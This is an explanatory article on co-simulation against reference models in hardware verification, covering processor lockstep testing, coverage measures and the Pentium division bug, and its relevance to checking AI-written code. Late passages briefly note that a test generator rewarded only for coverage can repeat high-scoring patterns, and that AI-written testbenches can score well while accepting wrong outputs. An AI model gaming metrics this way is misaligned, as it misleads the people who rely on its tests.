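# Co-simulation against a reference model as a check on AI-written code

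## Why do chip designers write the same behaviour twice?

Co-simulation against a reference model is a way of finding errors in a hardware design or a computer program. Engineers write the required behaviour twice, once as the design itself, which has to be fast, compact and manufacturable, and once as a reference model, a separate program that only computes what the design should do. They run both on the same inputs, compare the results as they go, and investigate every difference. Processor makers have long used this method. It now matters outside the chip industry because AI models (language models and the agents built on them) write a great deal of software that someone has to check for errors.

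### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification, a document that states what the chip must do. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual path from specification to finished device. Engineers first turn the specification into a register-transfer level (RTL) design, written in a language such as Verilog. A register is a small store that holds a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. The RTL design defines what each register will hold after the next tick, given the current inputs and register contents. Software tools then translate the design into a network of logic gates, place the gates and route the wires between them, and a factory makes the chip.

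An RTL design looks much like a program, and engineers can simulate it on an ordinary computer long before any chip exists. At that stage, fixing a mistake takes an edit and another round of tests. After manufacture, it usually takes a respin, which means changing the design and waiting months for the factory to make the chip again. Liu, Lu and colleagues point out in *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* that nobody can patch silicon the way a company patches software. Their example is the division fault in Intel's Pentium processor of the 1990s, which produced slightly wrong quotients for certain pairs of numbers and reportedly cost Intel about $475 million.

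### Where the right answers come from

Every test needs a source of right answers. Feeding inputs to a design and recording its output is easy, but telling whether that output is correct is much harder. Software researchers call this the oracle problem.

Suppose a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 255, and the specification requires any sum above 255 to come out as 255. An engineer can work out by hand that 3 plus 4 gives 7 and 200 plus 100 gives 255, but the circuit accepts 65,536 different pairs of numbers, which is too many to work out this way. Instead, the engineer writes a reference model, in this case one line of code that computes the smaller of *a* + *b* and 255, and the computer runs it to produce the answers.

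*Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced Co-simulation* (Kabylkas, Thorn and colleagues, 2021) explains that processors need the same solution on a larger scale. Engineers write some directed tests, with answers calculated beforehand, to check basic functions or reach a particular awkward case. For wider testing, they rely on generators that produce random streams of instructions, including combinations a person would be unlikely to think of. Nobody has calculated in advance what a random stream should do, so the engineers also run it on a software model of the processor, which the industry often calls the golden model, and look for differences between the model and the design.

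The software model can be far simpler than the processor it imitates. To run faster, a modern processor works on many instructions at once, predicts which way the program will branch, and keeps copies of memory nearby. The model executes one instruction, updates its registers and memory, and goes on to the next. A programmer should see the same results from both, and the model's simplicity leaves fewer places for mistakes.

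Running real software on a chip can miss bugs that comparison with a reference finds. Kabylkas and colleagues checked three open-source processor designs whose developers had already sent versions to be manufactured and reported that they ran the Linux operating system. Comparing the designs with a reference exposed nine bugs, and the researchers found four more when they also disturbed the designs' internal signals at random. A well-behaved Linux system would not have triggered most of them.

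### The testbench and the two teams

The code that surrounds a design during simulation is called the testbench. Little's *A Survey of Predictor Implementation using High-Level Language Co-simulation* describes the common arrangement, which the adder can illustrate. A stimulus generator picks the inputs, usually at random within constraints that exclude whatever cannot occur in use. Suppose it picks 200 and 100. The driver converts these numbers into electrical values on the simulated input wires at the right clock tick, and the monitor converts the values on the output wires back into a number. If the designer forgot the limit of 255 and kept only the lowest eight bits of the sum, the monitor reads 44, which is 300 minus 256. The reference computes 255 from the same inputs. The scoreboard compares the two results and reports a mismatch. A coverage collector records that the tests have now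 included a sum above 255.

According to Little, who calls the reference a predictor, it must be accurate and ideally free of the assumptions the designers made in building their version. It does not have to be manufacturable as hardware, but writing one in C or C++ for a complicated algorithm can still take almost as much effort as the design.

Companies accept that expense because a second reading of the specification can reveal ambiguities and faulty assumptions. Design engineers customarily read the specification and write the RTL design, while verification engineers read the same specification and write the reference and the testbench. If the adder's specification said only that the result must stay within eight bits, one reader would cap the sum at 255, while another would drop the ninth bit and get 44. If the two readers are on different teams, their disagreement shows up as a mismatch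 on the first large sum, and someone asks what the customer wanted. A single reader would build the same interpretation into both programs, and every test would pass. Little warns that many organisations cannot afford two teams, and that without them one faulty assumption can easily enter both the design and its test.

When companies keep separate design and verification teams, the verification team is larger. Zheng and colleagues cite 2024 figures showing that a chip project at its peak employs more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 design engineers, and that the design engineers spend around half their time on verification.

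### What verification costs, and how often chips need another try

The best-known figures come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, conducts with the Wilson Research Group. The newest edition, the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, was published in September 2026 and had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits (the survey's "IC/ASIC" group) and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Siemens reports that verification took 49% of project time in the IC/ASIC group and 51% in the FPGA group. Zheng and colleagues give a higher estimate of 60 to 70% of development cost and schedule.

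Despite that effort, only 5% of participants with fixed-circuit projects reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first chips back from the factory were good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Among FPGA participants, 98% reported that at least one non-trivial bug escaped into production.

The 14.4% and 5% figures come from surveys that recruited participants in the same way. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable, because the survey recruited from industry mailing lists until 2022 and has used a commercial sample provider since 2024. Harry Foster, the chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, put the historical level at around 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, but Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises caution when comparing exact values from before and after the change.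 The 2026 sample also leans towards processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right.

The 5% figure also doesn't measure how often co-simulation misses a fault. Foster's commentary, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), lists logic and functional errors as a major cause of respins, alongside firmware, power, clocking, timing and security, and he finds no single factor that explains the decline. Checking one component can't catch every failure. According to Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), every block of a chip can be correct and the product can still fail when hardware, software and workload interact under real operating conditions.

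### The same problem in AI-written code

Most software teams have relied on a lighter check than using two teams. The author of a change writes the code and some tests, and a colleague reads both before the change goes in. The use of AI models strains both the writing and the review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how human review fell behind at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team accepts) per engineer. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by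 a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, and the company is unusual in having an unlimited budget for AI tools. The same drift appears elsewhere, though. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing volume of pull requests may be leading developers to adopt AI for review, and between 13 and 23% of respondents let AI produce review comments autonomously.

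AI models also write the tests. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. When a coding agent had taken part, the odds that a pull request touched test code were 1.65 times as high as for changes of the same size in the same project without an agent, a difference of about nine percentage points in a typical project. The tests in agent-involved pull requests were also more likely to contain an explicit check on the result.

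More tests do not always mean more checking. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 agent-generated pull requests. The agents included test changes in 49.6% of those that changed code under test. Where they changed both code and tests, the tests exercised code that existing tests had missed in 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python cases. Counting tests, or the lines they exercise, also doesn't show where the expected answers came from. If an agent misread the task when it wrote the code, it may well write tests based on the same misreading, as in the earlier example of the adder with a single reader.

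Chip verification is heading the same way. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI or machine learning beyond the pilot stage, and the leading uses included generating testbenches and tests. AI is therefore already used in the work that was supposed to provide an independent check on the design. The figure does not show that AI models write most references, because the survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI and only 9.0% of participants described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work.

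### Four conditions

If a design matches its reference on every test, that is evidence the design is correct only to the extent that four conditions hold.

1. The reference is right. A mistake in the reference raises false alarms against a sound design, and an engineer who trusts the reference too much may "correct" the design into error. The specification itself can be the culprit. Writing about the survey's 2022 edition, Foster named changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as a common complaint, and an author who works faithfully from a wrong document produces a wrong reference.

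2. The comparison sees the relevant behaviour. Suppose the adder has a second output that signals when a sum has exceeded 255. If the scoreboard compares only the sums, that signal can be wrong on every test without anyone noticing.

3. The stimulus reaches the fault. An adder that mishandles sums above 255 passes every test in which both numbers are below 128. In a processor the fault may need a long and unlikely sequence of events, which neither random streams nor directed tests happen to produce.

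4. The two programs do not share the error. If the design and the reference both drop the ninth bit, both give 44 for 200 plus 100, and the scoreboard records a pass.

If the reference were perfect, the fourth condition would follow from the first. Real references contain mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether the design contains the same ones. Engineers can look for breaches of the second and third conditions by listing the outputs that the scoreboard never compares or the lines of code that no test executes. A shared error is harder to find because the test results look the same as they would for two correct programs. Chip designers customarily split the work between two teams largely to make such errors less likely, and a developer who asks one AI model for both the code and its tests loses that protection. For organisations that cannot staff two teams, Little recommends using an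 established third-party library as the reference, because the people who wrote it did not work from the designer's assumptions.

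## How does co-simulation compare a design with its reference?

In the adder example, the scoreboard catches the missing cap by comparing the design's 44 with the reference's 255. It must pair the 44 with the right inputs, 200 and 100, because even a correct adder will fail the check if the scoreboard pairs its outputs with the wrong inputs. Much of the engineering in co-simulation goes into pairing results correctly and handling behaviour that the reference cannot compute.

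### Comparing by clock tick or by result

Suppose another designer gets the cap right but adds a register before the output so the chip can run at a higher clock speed. Every sum now appears one tick later.

| Clock tick | Inputs | Reference | Design | Same at this tick? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 4 | 7 | nothing yet | no |
| 2 | 200 + 100 | 255 | 7 | no |
| 3 | 10 + 20 | 30 | 255 | no |
| 4 | none | nothing | 30 | no |

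A tick-by-tick comparison finds a mismatch in every row, although all three of the design's sums are right. Engineers can add the same delay to the reference to make it cycle-accurate, meaning that it reproduces the design's timing as well as its values. Or they can keep the reference untimed, put its answers in a queue, and compare each result the design produces with the answer at the front of the queue. The queue then holds 7, 255 and 30, the design produces the same values in the same order, and the test passes.

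Chen, in *Bridging the Verification Gap in DSP Designs*, compared an RTL design for a noise-cancelling filter with its reference at each clock tick. The reference was a MATLAB function that computes one tick's worth of filtering per call. Microsoft's Copilot had written both. Chen reports two arithmetic errors in the RTL design, which stored products in too few bits and scaled one of them wrongly. A third bug stopped the code from compiling, so finding it didn't require a comparison. After the corrections, the filter's output matched the reference at every tick.

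Cycle-accurate references take a lot of work to maintain. Each time the designers add a register, someone has to update the reference, even though the specification has not changed. Whoever writes the reference also has to know how the design works internally, which makes it harder to work from the specification alone.

An untimed reference avoids both problems. Coulter used one in *Offloading Complex Mathematical Computations in SystemVerilog Testbenches* to check the error-correcting circuit of an Ethernet controller. The circuit works on blocks of 5,440 bits, which arrive over many ticks. The testbench collects a whole input block, waits several ticks for the corresponding output block, and sends both to a Python program. That program repeats the calculation with an existing software library and compares the results. The circuit's delay doesn't affect the comparison, and the simulation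 continues without waiting for the result. Coulter's reference is also the kind of third-party library that Little recommends.

An untimed comparison doesn't check timing, so an adder passes whether it produces the correct sum after one tick or fifty. If the specification sets a time limit, the testbench needs a separate check for it. The testbench also needs a time-out, because a design that never produces a result leaves nothing to compare.

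### Comparing by instruction

The time a processor takes to finish an instruction varies. It may take a few ticks when the data is nearby and hundreds when the data has to come from main memory, so engineers compare the design with the reference after each instruction instead of after a fixed delay. In *Generalizing Tandem Simulation*, Xing, Gupta and Malik explain that the testbench needs a map from each register in the reference to the matching signals in the design, and a condition that marks when an instruction finishes. They extended the method to accelerators (special-purpose circuits such as encryption engines) by treating each command the circuit receives as an instruction.

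For a processor, the reference is usually an instruction-set simulator, a program that carries out machine instructions one at a time. Spike is a widely used simulator for RISC-V, an open standard that defines a set of instructions and what each must do. lowRISC's *Co-simulation System* documents how engineers run Spike beside Ibex, a RISC-V processor core:

1. Ibex retires an instruction, meaning that it completes the instruction and makes the result permanent.
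2. The testbench calls a function named `step` and passes it the program counter (the address of that instruction), the register that Ibex wrote, and the value it wrote there.
3. Spike executes one instruction from its own copy of the program.
4. The function checks that Spike executed the same instruction and wrote the same value to the same register. It also checks Spike's reads and writes of data memory against those that the testbench observed from Ibex.
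5. If anything differs, the function reports a failure.

If an instruction cannot complete, for instance because its code is illegal, the function checks that Spike stops on the same instruction.

Engineers call this arrangement lockstep. Kabylkas and colleagues explain the problems with simpler methods. The simplest is to let both programs run to the end and compare the final contents of registers and memory. By then a later instruction may have overwritten a wrong value, and if the value survives, the engineer has to search the whole run for its origin. Comparing complete logs after the run solves both problems, but it fails when something outside the processor interrupts one of the two runs.

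A bug that Kabylkas and colleagues found shows the advantage of stopping at the first mismatch. Their reference was *Dromajo*, a RISC-V emulator that Esperanto built for co-simulation from earlier work by Fabrice Bellard. When a test program divided −1 by 1, Dromajo put −1 in the destination register, but the processor being tested, CVA6, put 0 there. The run halted on that instruction, which made the faulty divider the obvious place to look.

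Simulating an RTL design is slow, but Dromajo on its own executes about 17 million instructions per second. Engineers can therefore run a long program on Dromajo alone, save the registers and memory at intervals, and then start co-simulations from the saved points in parallel. The saved points do not include the contents of the processor's caches or branch-prediction tables, so each co-simulation starts with these empty and may miss bugs that depend on them.

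*Functional Verification for Agile Processor Development* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes DiffTest, the framework that the developers of XiangShan, a fast open-source RISC-V processor, use for the same purpose. Designers place probes in the RTL code that report what the processor does, and DiffTest compares these reports with the results of an instruction-set simulator, usually NEMU. The framework's documentation, *DiffTest*, lists more than thirty kinds of probe. Those for executed instructions, general-purpose registers, control registers, and exceptions and interrupts are mandatory. The probe for memory stores is optional, so two projects that both use DiffTest may not check the same things.

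After a mismatch, DiffTest prints the state of the registers and the most recent instructions. It can also rerun the simulation from a snapshot taken shortly before the failure, this time recording every signal. Xu and colleagues used this on a cache bug in XiangShan that appeared only after 168 hours of simulation. Rerunning the final 30,800 clock cycles took three minutes. A later version, *DiffTest-H* (2025), runs the design on an FPGA or a hardware emulator and only the comparison on an ordinary server.

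### Events the reference cannot compute

Spike can calculate the result of a division, but it can't predict when a network card will send an interrupt. An interrupt makes the processor suspend its program, run a routine called a handler, and then resume. Xu and colleagues point out that correct processors take the same interrupt at different places in a program. A simple simulator responds before the next instruction, while a processor with several instructions in progress may finish some of them first. The specification allows both, but from that point on the simulator and the processor are executing different instructions.

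The testbench has to keep the processor and the reference model in step when an interrupt arrives. With Dromajo, the testbench waits until the processor takes the interrupt, then calls Dromajo's `raise_interrupt` function with the cause, and Dromajo jumps to the handler too. With Ibex, the testbench instead passes the state of the incoming interrupt signals to Spike, which takes the interrupt at the next step if the RISC-V rules require it. If a processor wrongly ignored an interrupt, Dromajo would never receive the call and would carry on alongside the faulty processor, whereas Spike would enter the handler alone and the next comparison would fail.

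Timers and devices cause a similar problem, because a program that reads the clock or a keyboard gets a value that the reference cannot derive from the program. As *Differential testing (QEMU / Spike)* describes, the small emulator project xemu skips the comparison for any instruction that reads a device and copies the resulting values into the reference. Counters of elapsed clock ticks cannot match either, because an untimed reference has no ticks. lowRISC's instructions for running a standard benchmark on Ibex include switching off the part that prints these counters, since reading one causes a mismatch.

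Fast processors start instructions as soon as their data is ready, whatever their order in the program. Designs such as XiangShan still retire them in program order, and the comparison takes place at retirement, so out-of-order execution is not a major obstacle. Graphics processors (GPUs) can be harder to check. Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification*, built a lockstep comparison for Vortex, an open-source GPU, and saw one instruction retire after two that follow it in the program. Their testbench sorts the retired instructions by a serial number that Vortex gives each one when it starts. A single load from memory could also produce several partial records, which the testbench has to merge before the comparison.

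The specification also deliberately leaves some behaviour open. Xu and colleagues counted at least 120 rules that allow designs to differ in RISC-V's most privileged control registers. Most of these differences are fixed for a given design, so engineers can set them in the reference beforehand. Others depend on timing. For example, if the operating system adds an entry to the table that translates memory addresses, a fast processor may hold the new entry briefly in a buffer. An instruction that needs the entry too soon will raise a page fault, which the operating system then handles. The reference has no such buffer, so it uses the new entry at once. Both behaviours are legal, so DiffTest lets the processor's page fault trigger one in the reference, and then requires the two to agree again.

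### Copied values go unchecked

Each of these repairs removes a check, because once the testbench copies the design's value into the reference, the two match no matter what the design produced.

In *VSpector*, Jia, You and colleagues (2026) found a fault in XiangShan that escaped in this way. When one of the processor's performance counters overflows, the processor sets an overflow flag, and it must eventually set another bit that marks an interrupt as waiting. XiangShan sends the request to set that bit for only one clock tick. If software writes to the same register in that tick, the write takes priority and the request is lost. The overflow flag stays set and blocks any further request from that counter, so the interrupt never comes.

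NEMU could not expose this because its performance counters always read zero, a simplification the specification permits, and so never overflow. If DiffTest compared XiangShan's waiting-interrupt bit with NEMU's, it would report an error at every correct overflow, so it copies the bit from XiangShan into NEMU instead. When XiangShan fails to set the bit, both hold zero and the comparison passes.

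Jia and colleagues found the fault by having an AI model check the RTL code against individual rules in the written specification. This search found 73 bugs in XiangShan and CVA6. They also ran random programs on each processor for 24 hours, with the usual comparison against NEMU or Spike. These runs exposed only two of the 73 bugs, plus four that the AI-based search had missed. Copying explains only some of the gap, because at least one of the bugs missed by the random programs needed a long sequence of events that they never produced.

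Where the testbench gets its information also matters. Ibex fetches some instructions that it never executes, so the testbench doesn't compare fetches with Spike's. It notifies Spike only when a failed fetch should stop the program. When Ibex runs with an instruction cache, the testbench has to detect these failures inside the processor, behind the cache. lowRISC warns that if the cache wrongly ignores a failure, the testbench doesn't detect it or notify Spike, and Ibex and Spike both continue running. A separate testbench for the cache covers that case.

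Engineers can also copy more selectively. When several processor cores share memory, the value one core reads may depend on which other core wrote last, and a reference that imitates a single core has no information about the other cores' writes. DiffTest keeps a record of the stores that enter the caches. If a core reads a value that differs from the reference's, DiffTest checks the record to see whether another core could have written it, and copies the value into the reference only if one could have. This check caught the cache bug that took 168 hours to appear, because the core had received data that did not match the record.

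Moussa and colleagues copied values from the design into the reference more freely. They ran a two-core program in which the cores raced to use the same memory, recorded what Vortex read wherever the outcome depended on the race, and ran the reference again with those values. In the first run, 5,314 of 5,432 retired instructions matched, and in the second all of them did. This shows that Vortex computed correctly from what it read. Moussa and colleagues state that they assumed it read the right values, and they confirmed this for this program by tracing the first disputed read. On a program with random interrupts, the procedure reduced 116 mismatches only to seven, because Vortex and the reference took the interrupts at different instructions. For that program, the researchers had to rely on comparing the final contents of memory.

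### Nine bugs, then thirteen

In their 2021 study, Kabylkas and colleagues tested the CVA6 processor from ETH Zurich, BlackParrot from the University of Washington and Boston University, and BOOM from Berkeley. Each processor ran about 350 test programs alongside Dromajo, and roughly a third of the programs were random.

Comparison alone exposed four bugs in CVA6, four in BlackParrot and one in BOOM. BlackParrot treated signed numbers as unsigned in some divisions, and it accepted certain illegal instructions. After a page fault, BOOM recorded an address that was off by two.

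The researchers then ran the same programs again with what they call a logic fuzzer. It disturbs signals inside the design, whereas most fuzzers feed a design random inputs, and it does so only where a disturbance should affect only speed. For example, it might mark a queue as full when it has room, so other parts of the processor have to wait, or scramble the table used to predict which way a branch will go, so the processor mispredicts and has to recover. A correct processor takes a different number of ticks but produces the same results. The technique depends on comparing by instruction, since a comparison with a cycle-accurate reference would show a mismatch at the first artificial delay.

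Fuzzing exposed two more bugs in CVA6 and two in BlackParrot, but none in BOOM. When one of BlackParrot's internal queues was busy, the processor lost commands and then executed instructions from the wrong address. In CVA6, a false "full" signal could permanently hang the circuit that shares out memory access. The fuzzer also produced two false alarms, one in CVA6 and one in BOOM. A disturbance can put a processor into a state that no real program would reach, so someone has to investigate each failure before calling it a bug. The designers confirmed all thirteen bugs.

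### Which program is wrong?

A mismatch shows only that two programs differ. The fault may lie in the design, the reference or the testbench, or the specification may allow both results. Engineers start at the first instruction where the results differ, look up what the specification requires there, and trace each value back to the code that produced it. Arithmetic is enough to show which result is correct for −1 divided by 1, but in other cases engineers may need to ask the designer. For example, RISC-V requires the last bit of the destination address to be cleared in one kind of jump. Dromajo cleared it, but BlackParrot did not. BlackParrot's designer agreed that this was a bug and said it arose because that jump is encoded differently from the others.

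Bugs in the reference often cause mismatches. When Xu and colleagues ran generated programs on NutShell, a simpler processor than XiangShan, they found 33 bugs in the processor and 18 in its reference that an earlier method had missed. Testbenches cause false alarms too. Kabylkas and colleagues traced some mismatches to the standard way of loading test programs, because its timing depended on how busy the host computer was.

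Engineers may decide not to correct a faulty program as soon as they find it. Vortex has the same jump fault as BlackParrot and can put an odd address in its program counter. It keeps running because it rounds the address down before fetching the instruction. The reference did not round down, so it read bytes from two neighbouring instructions and aborted. Moussa and colleagues first made the reference clear the lowest bit, as the specification requires, but its program counter then differed from Vortex's 21,968 times. They reversed that change and made the reference copy Vortex's behaviour, including the odd addresses.

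The reference followed the specification, and the 21,968 mismatches that Moussa and colleagues describe as phantoms all came from one real fault in Vortex. Changing the reference to imitate the fault allowed the rest of the testing to continue, but the comparison can no longer detect it. Moussa and colleagues list the fault as an open bug and note that whoever repairs Vortex must change the reference at the same time.

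In that case the engineers knew what they were hiding. *SimFuzz* (2026), a study of randomly generated test programs, found 17 bugs in RISC-V processors and their references. Some of the bugs were in both XiangShan and NEMU, so comparing those two could not reveal them.

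## Which inputs are tried, and what does coverage measure?

Comparison with a reference can also miss a fault that only the design contains, if no test happens to trigger it. Suppose the designer of the capped adder remembers the limit of 255 but gets the boundary wrong by one:

```
sum = a + b;
result = sum;
if (sum > 256)
    result = 255;
```

Here `sum` has nine bits and `result` has eight, so the second line keeps only the lowest eight bits. The condition should read `sum > 255`. As it stands, the cap doesn't apply to a sum of 256, so the adder outputs 0 instead of 255. Every other sum comes out right. Of the 65,536 possible pairs of numbers, 255 add to 256, or about one pair in 257.

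### Choosing the inputs

An engineer who has seen this kind of mistake before would write directed tests for 255 + 0 and 128 + 128, whose sums are at and just above the limit, and would find the fault at once. Directed tests work well for mistakes that engineers can foresee, but each one takes effort to write.

In constrained-random generation, the engineer's rules can exclude illegal inputs and also make promising ones more common. For the adder, a generator might pick *a* between 2 and 254, then choose *b* so that the sum is 254, 255, 256 or 257 with equal probability. One test in four then triggers the fault, instead of one in 257. The engineer only has to suspect that something could go wrong near the limit, without guessing what.

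Coverage-guided fuzzing uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. The fuzzer starts with a few inputs, changes them at random, and runs the design on each variant. If a variant reaches a part of the design that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Over many rounds, the fuzzer can reach situations that a single randomly generated input would rarely produce.

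Singh, Rostami and colleagues explain in *What the Fuzz! Pushing Beyond Randomness in Hardware Security with Generative AI* (2026) that faulty hardware rarely crashes in an obvious way, so a hardware fuzzer needs a reference or some other checker to detect wrong behaviour. They also say these fuzzers stall because random changes to a machine-code program often make it invalid or pointless, the fuzzer soon covers the easily reached parts of the design, and RTL simulation is slow.

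Newer fuzzers train an AI model to write the instruction streams. One such fuzzer, GenHuzz, found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in tests on three RISC-V processors. It rewards its generator for valid and varied programs as well as for new coverage, because a generator trained only to raise coverage can end up repeating patterns that score well. The later GoldenFuzz first trains its generator on the faster reference model and uses RTL simulation only after the generator's programs execute properly.

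### The odds of missing a fault

If a fraction *p* of inputs triggers a fault, one random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For the adder, *p* is 255/65,536, so 200 random tests miss the fault about 46% of the time, and 1,000 miss it about 2% of the time.

Rarer faults take more random tests to find. In one experiment with separately written programs, a fault affected 419 of a million random inputs. Two hundred tests would miss it about 92% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 7,150 tests. If a small fraction *p* of inputs triggers a fault, a 95% chance of hitting it takes roughly 3/*p* tests, so a fault that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many.

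Trying every input would remove luck, and for the 8-bit adder this is easy. But two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 combinations, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years.

Simulated hardware runs much slower than that. Bentley reports in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* that a simulation of the whole chip advanced by only 3 to 5 clock ticks per second on computers with Pentium III processors. Intel used several thousand computers and simulated about 238 billion ticks before sending the design to the factory. A real chip running at 1 GHz completes that many ticks in about four minutes.

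### The Pentium division bug

Intel's costly division fault had a much rarer trigger than either example above. According to Gwennap's December 1994 analysis, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, the Pentium calculated two bits of a quotient at a time. At each step it used the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next digit in a 2,048-entry table. The digits ranged from −2 to 2, and a negative digit could correct an earlier one that was slightly too large. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0, and later steps could not correct an error that large.

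Errors were rare, even though five of the table's 2,048 entries were bad. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from photographs of the chip, explains that a division reached a bad entry only after an adder inside the divider had produced an unlucky pattern several times in a row. Gwennap gives Intel's estimate that 1.14 × 10^−10 of all operand pairs, about one in nine billion, gave a wrong result, and notes that this was consistent with more than a trillion test cases that Intel had run. At that rate, a billion random divisions miss the fault 89% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 26 billion.

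Restricting the tests to the right divisors would have made the fault much easier to find. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, worked out that divisions by numbers just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 failed about once in 200,000. About 600,000 tests with such divisors would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. In the best-known example, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. That divisor fits the pattern because it is one less than 3 × 2^20, and scaling a divisor by a power of two doesn't affect this fault. But Coe found the pattern by studying divisions that had already gone wrong.

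The fault became public because a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, compared two implementations. He was summing the reciprocals of certain prime numbers on several computers, and in October 1994 the total from a Pentium differed from the total from an older Intel 486 by far more than rounding could explain (Nicely, 2011, *Pentium FDIV flaw*). He narrowed the difference down to a single pair of primes, then ruled out the programming language, the motherboard and the circuits that connect the processor to other devices. He had already spent months investigating an earlier discrepancy, and had found a bug in his compiler while doing so.

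The 486 had in effect served as the reference, and it used a different method of division. Intel had found the fault some months before Nicely, apparently while testing a similar divider for its next processor. Any correct division program would have exposed the fault, given the right pair of numbers.

### Four measures of coverage

Engineers cannot know *p* for a fault they haven't found, but they can measure how much of the design their tests have reached. Antmicro's *Enhancing coverage reporting in Verilator* (2025) describes how Verilator, an open-source simulator, does this by inserting counters into the design's code. Each counter goes up when a particular statement runs or a particular bit changes. Users mostly need to know which counters are still at zero.

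The faulty adder shows how the common measures differ:

| Measure | What it requires | Inputs that reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | every line runs | 200 + 100 |
| Branch coverage | the condition is true at least once and false at least once | 200 + 100, 3 + 4 |
| Toggle coverage | every bit of every signal changes from 0 to 1 and back | 0 + 0, 255 + 255, 0 + 0, 1 + 0, 0 + 0 |
| Functional coverage | every situation on an engineer's list occurs; here, sums below 255, of 255, of 256 and above 256 | 3 + 4, 255 + 0, 128 + 128, 200 + 100 |

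The adder passes every test in the first three rows, although it is faulty. Only 128 + 128 exposes the mistake.

A simulator can work out line, branch and toggle coverage from the design's code alone. For functional coverage, an engineer has to read the specification and list the situations that matter. The Verilator manual, from Veripool, describes support for such lists and for "crosses", which count combinations, such as each type of instruction with each type of interrupt. Tests can cover the whole list and still miss a fault if the list leaves out a situation that matters. If the engineer had listed only sums up to 255 and sums above 255, testing 3 + 4 and 200 + 100 would have given full functional coverage and missed the fault. Zheng and colleagues state that no single measure can show that verification is complete.

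Coverage is more useful for finding what the tests have left out. Intel's engineers wrote a new suite of more than 12,000 test programs for the Pentium 4 and then measured how many paths through the chip's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions) the suite used. Bentley reports that it used less than 10% of them. Many of the unused paths dealt with events such as page faults, which the test writers had avoided because simulating them took so long. When the team changed the tests to include these events, it found several bugs in previously untested logic.

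Even a well-funded team does not reach every condition it tracks. By the time Intel sent the design to the factory, its engineers were tracking almost 2.5 million conditions inside the chip's units and had reached nearly 90% of them. They were also tracking more than 250,000 conditions between units and had reached 75% of those.

### Missing features and wrong answers

If the designer had forgotten the cap and written only the first two lines of the adder, the single test 3 + 4 would have given complete line and branch coverage, because the code would have contained no line or condition for the missing feature. The Pentium's table had a similar gap. Intel built it as 112 rows of logic, each of which filled in one or more entries, and no row corresponded to the missing entries. Tests could have used every row without reaching a bad entry. A list of situations drawn from the specification can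 reveal such an omission, but only if its author thought of the missing feature.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the checker is right. Deleting the adder's scoreboard wouldn't change any coverage figure, because the same inputs would still run the same lines.

Coverage is an easy target to give an AI model that writes tests. In *ChatTest* (Wan, Su and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes testbenches for hardware designs, and another reads the coverage report and requests tests for whatever is missing. The system averaged 87.75% functional coverage on 20 designs. Wan and colleagues also compared line coverage, toggle coverage and the share of testbenches that ran without syntax errors. A testbench that accepts wrong outputs could do well on all four measures.

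Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how many faults such tests catch when AI models write both the code and the tests. Five AI models wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four public benchmarks. Half came from the original task descriptions and half from versions with deliberate defects, such as ambiguities or missing details. Each benchmark supplies a reference solution, and the researchers counted a program as faulty if its output differed from the reference's on at least one test.

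They found 73,785 faulty programs, many of which almost any test would expose. To concentrate on hard cases, they discarded faults that more than a quarter of the tests triggered, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each AI model and task. This left 6,066.

An AI model then wrote a pool of tests for the faulty programs. The researchers drew tests from the pool at random, keeping each one that raised coverage, until the selected tests covered as much as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each fault with line coverage and with branch coverage. They also did it with mutants (copies of a program with a small deliberate fault), keeping each test that exposed a mutant the tests already selected had missed.

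A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the reference's, but it detects the fault only if the test's own expected answer also shows that the output is wrong. Tests chosen for line coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen with mutants 32.2%. All three sets detected only about 1 to 2% of the faults. The whole pool of tests detected between 3 and 8%, depending on the benchmark.

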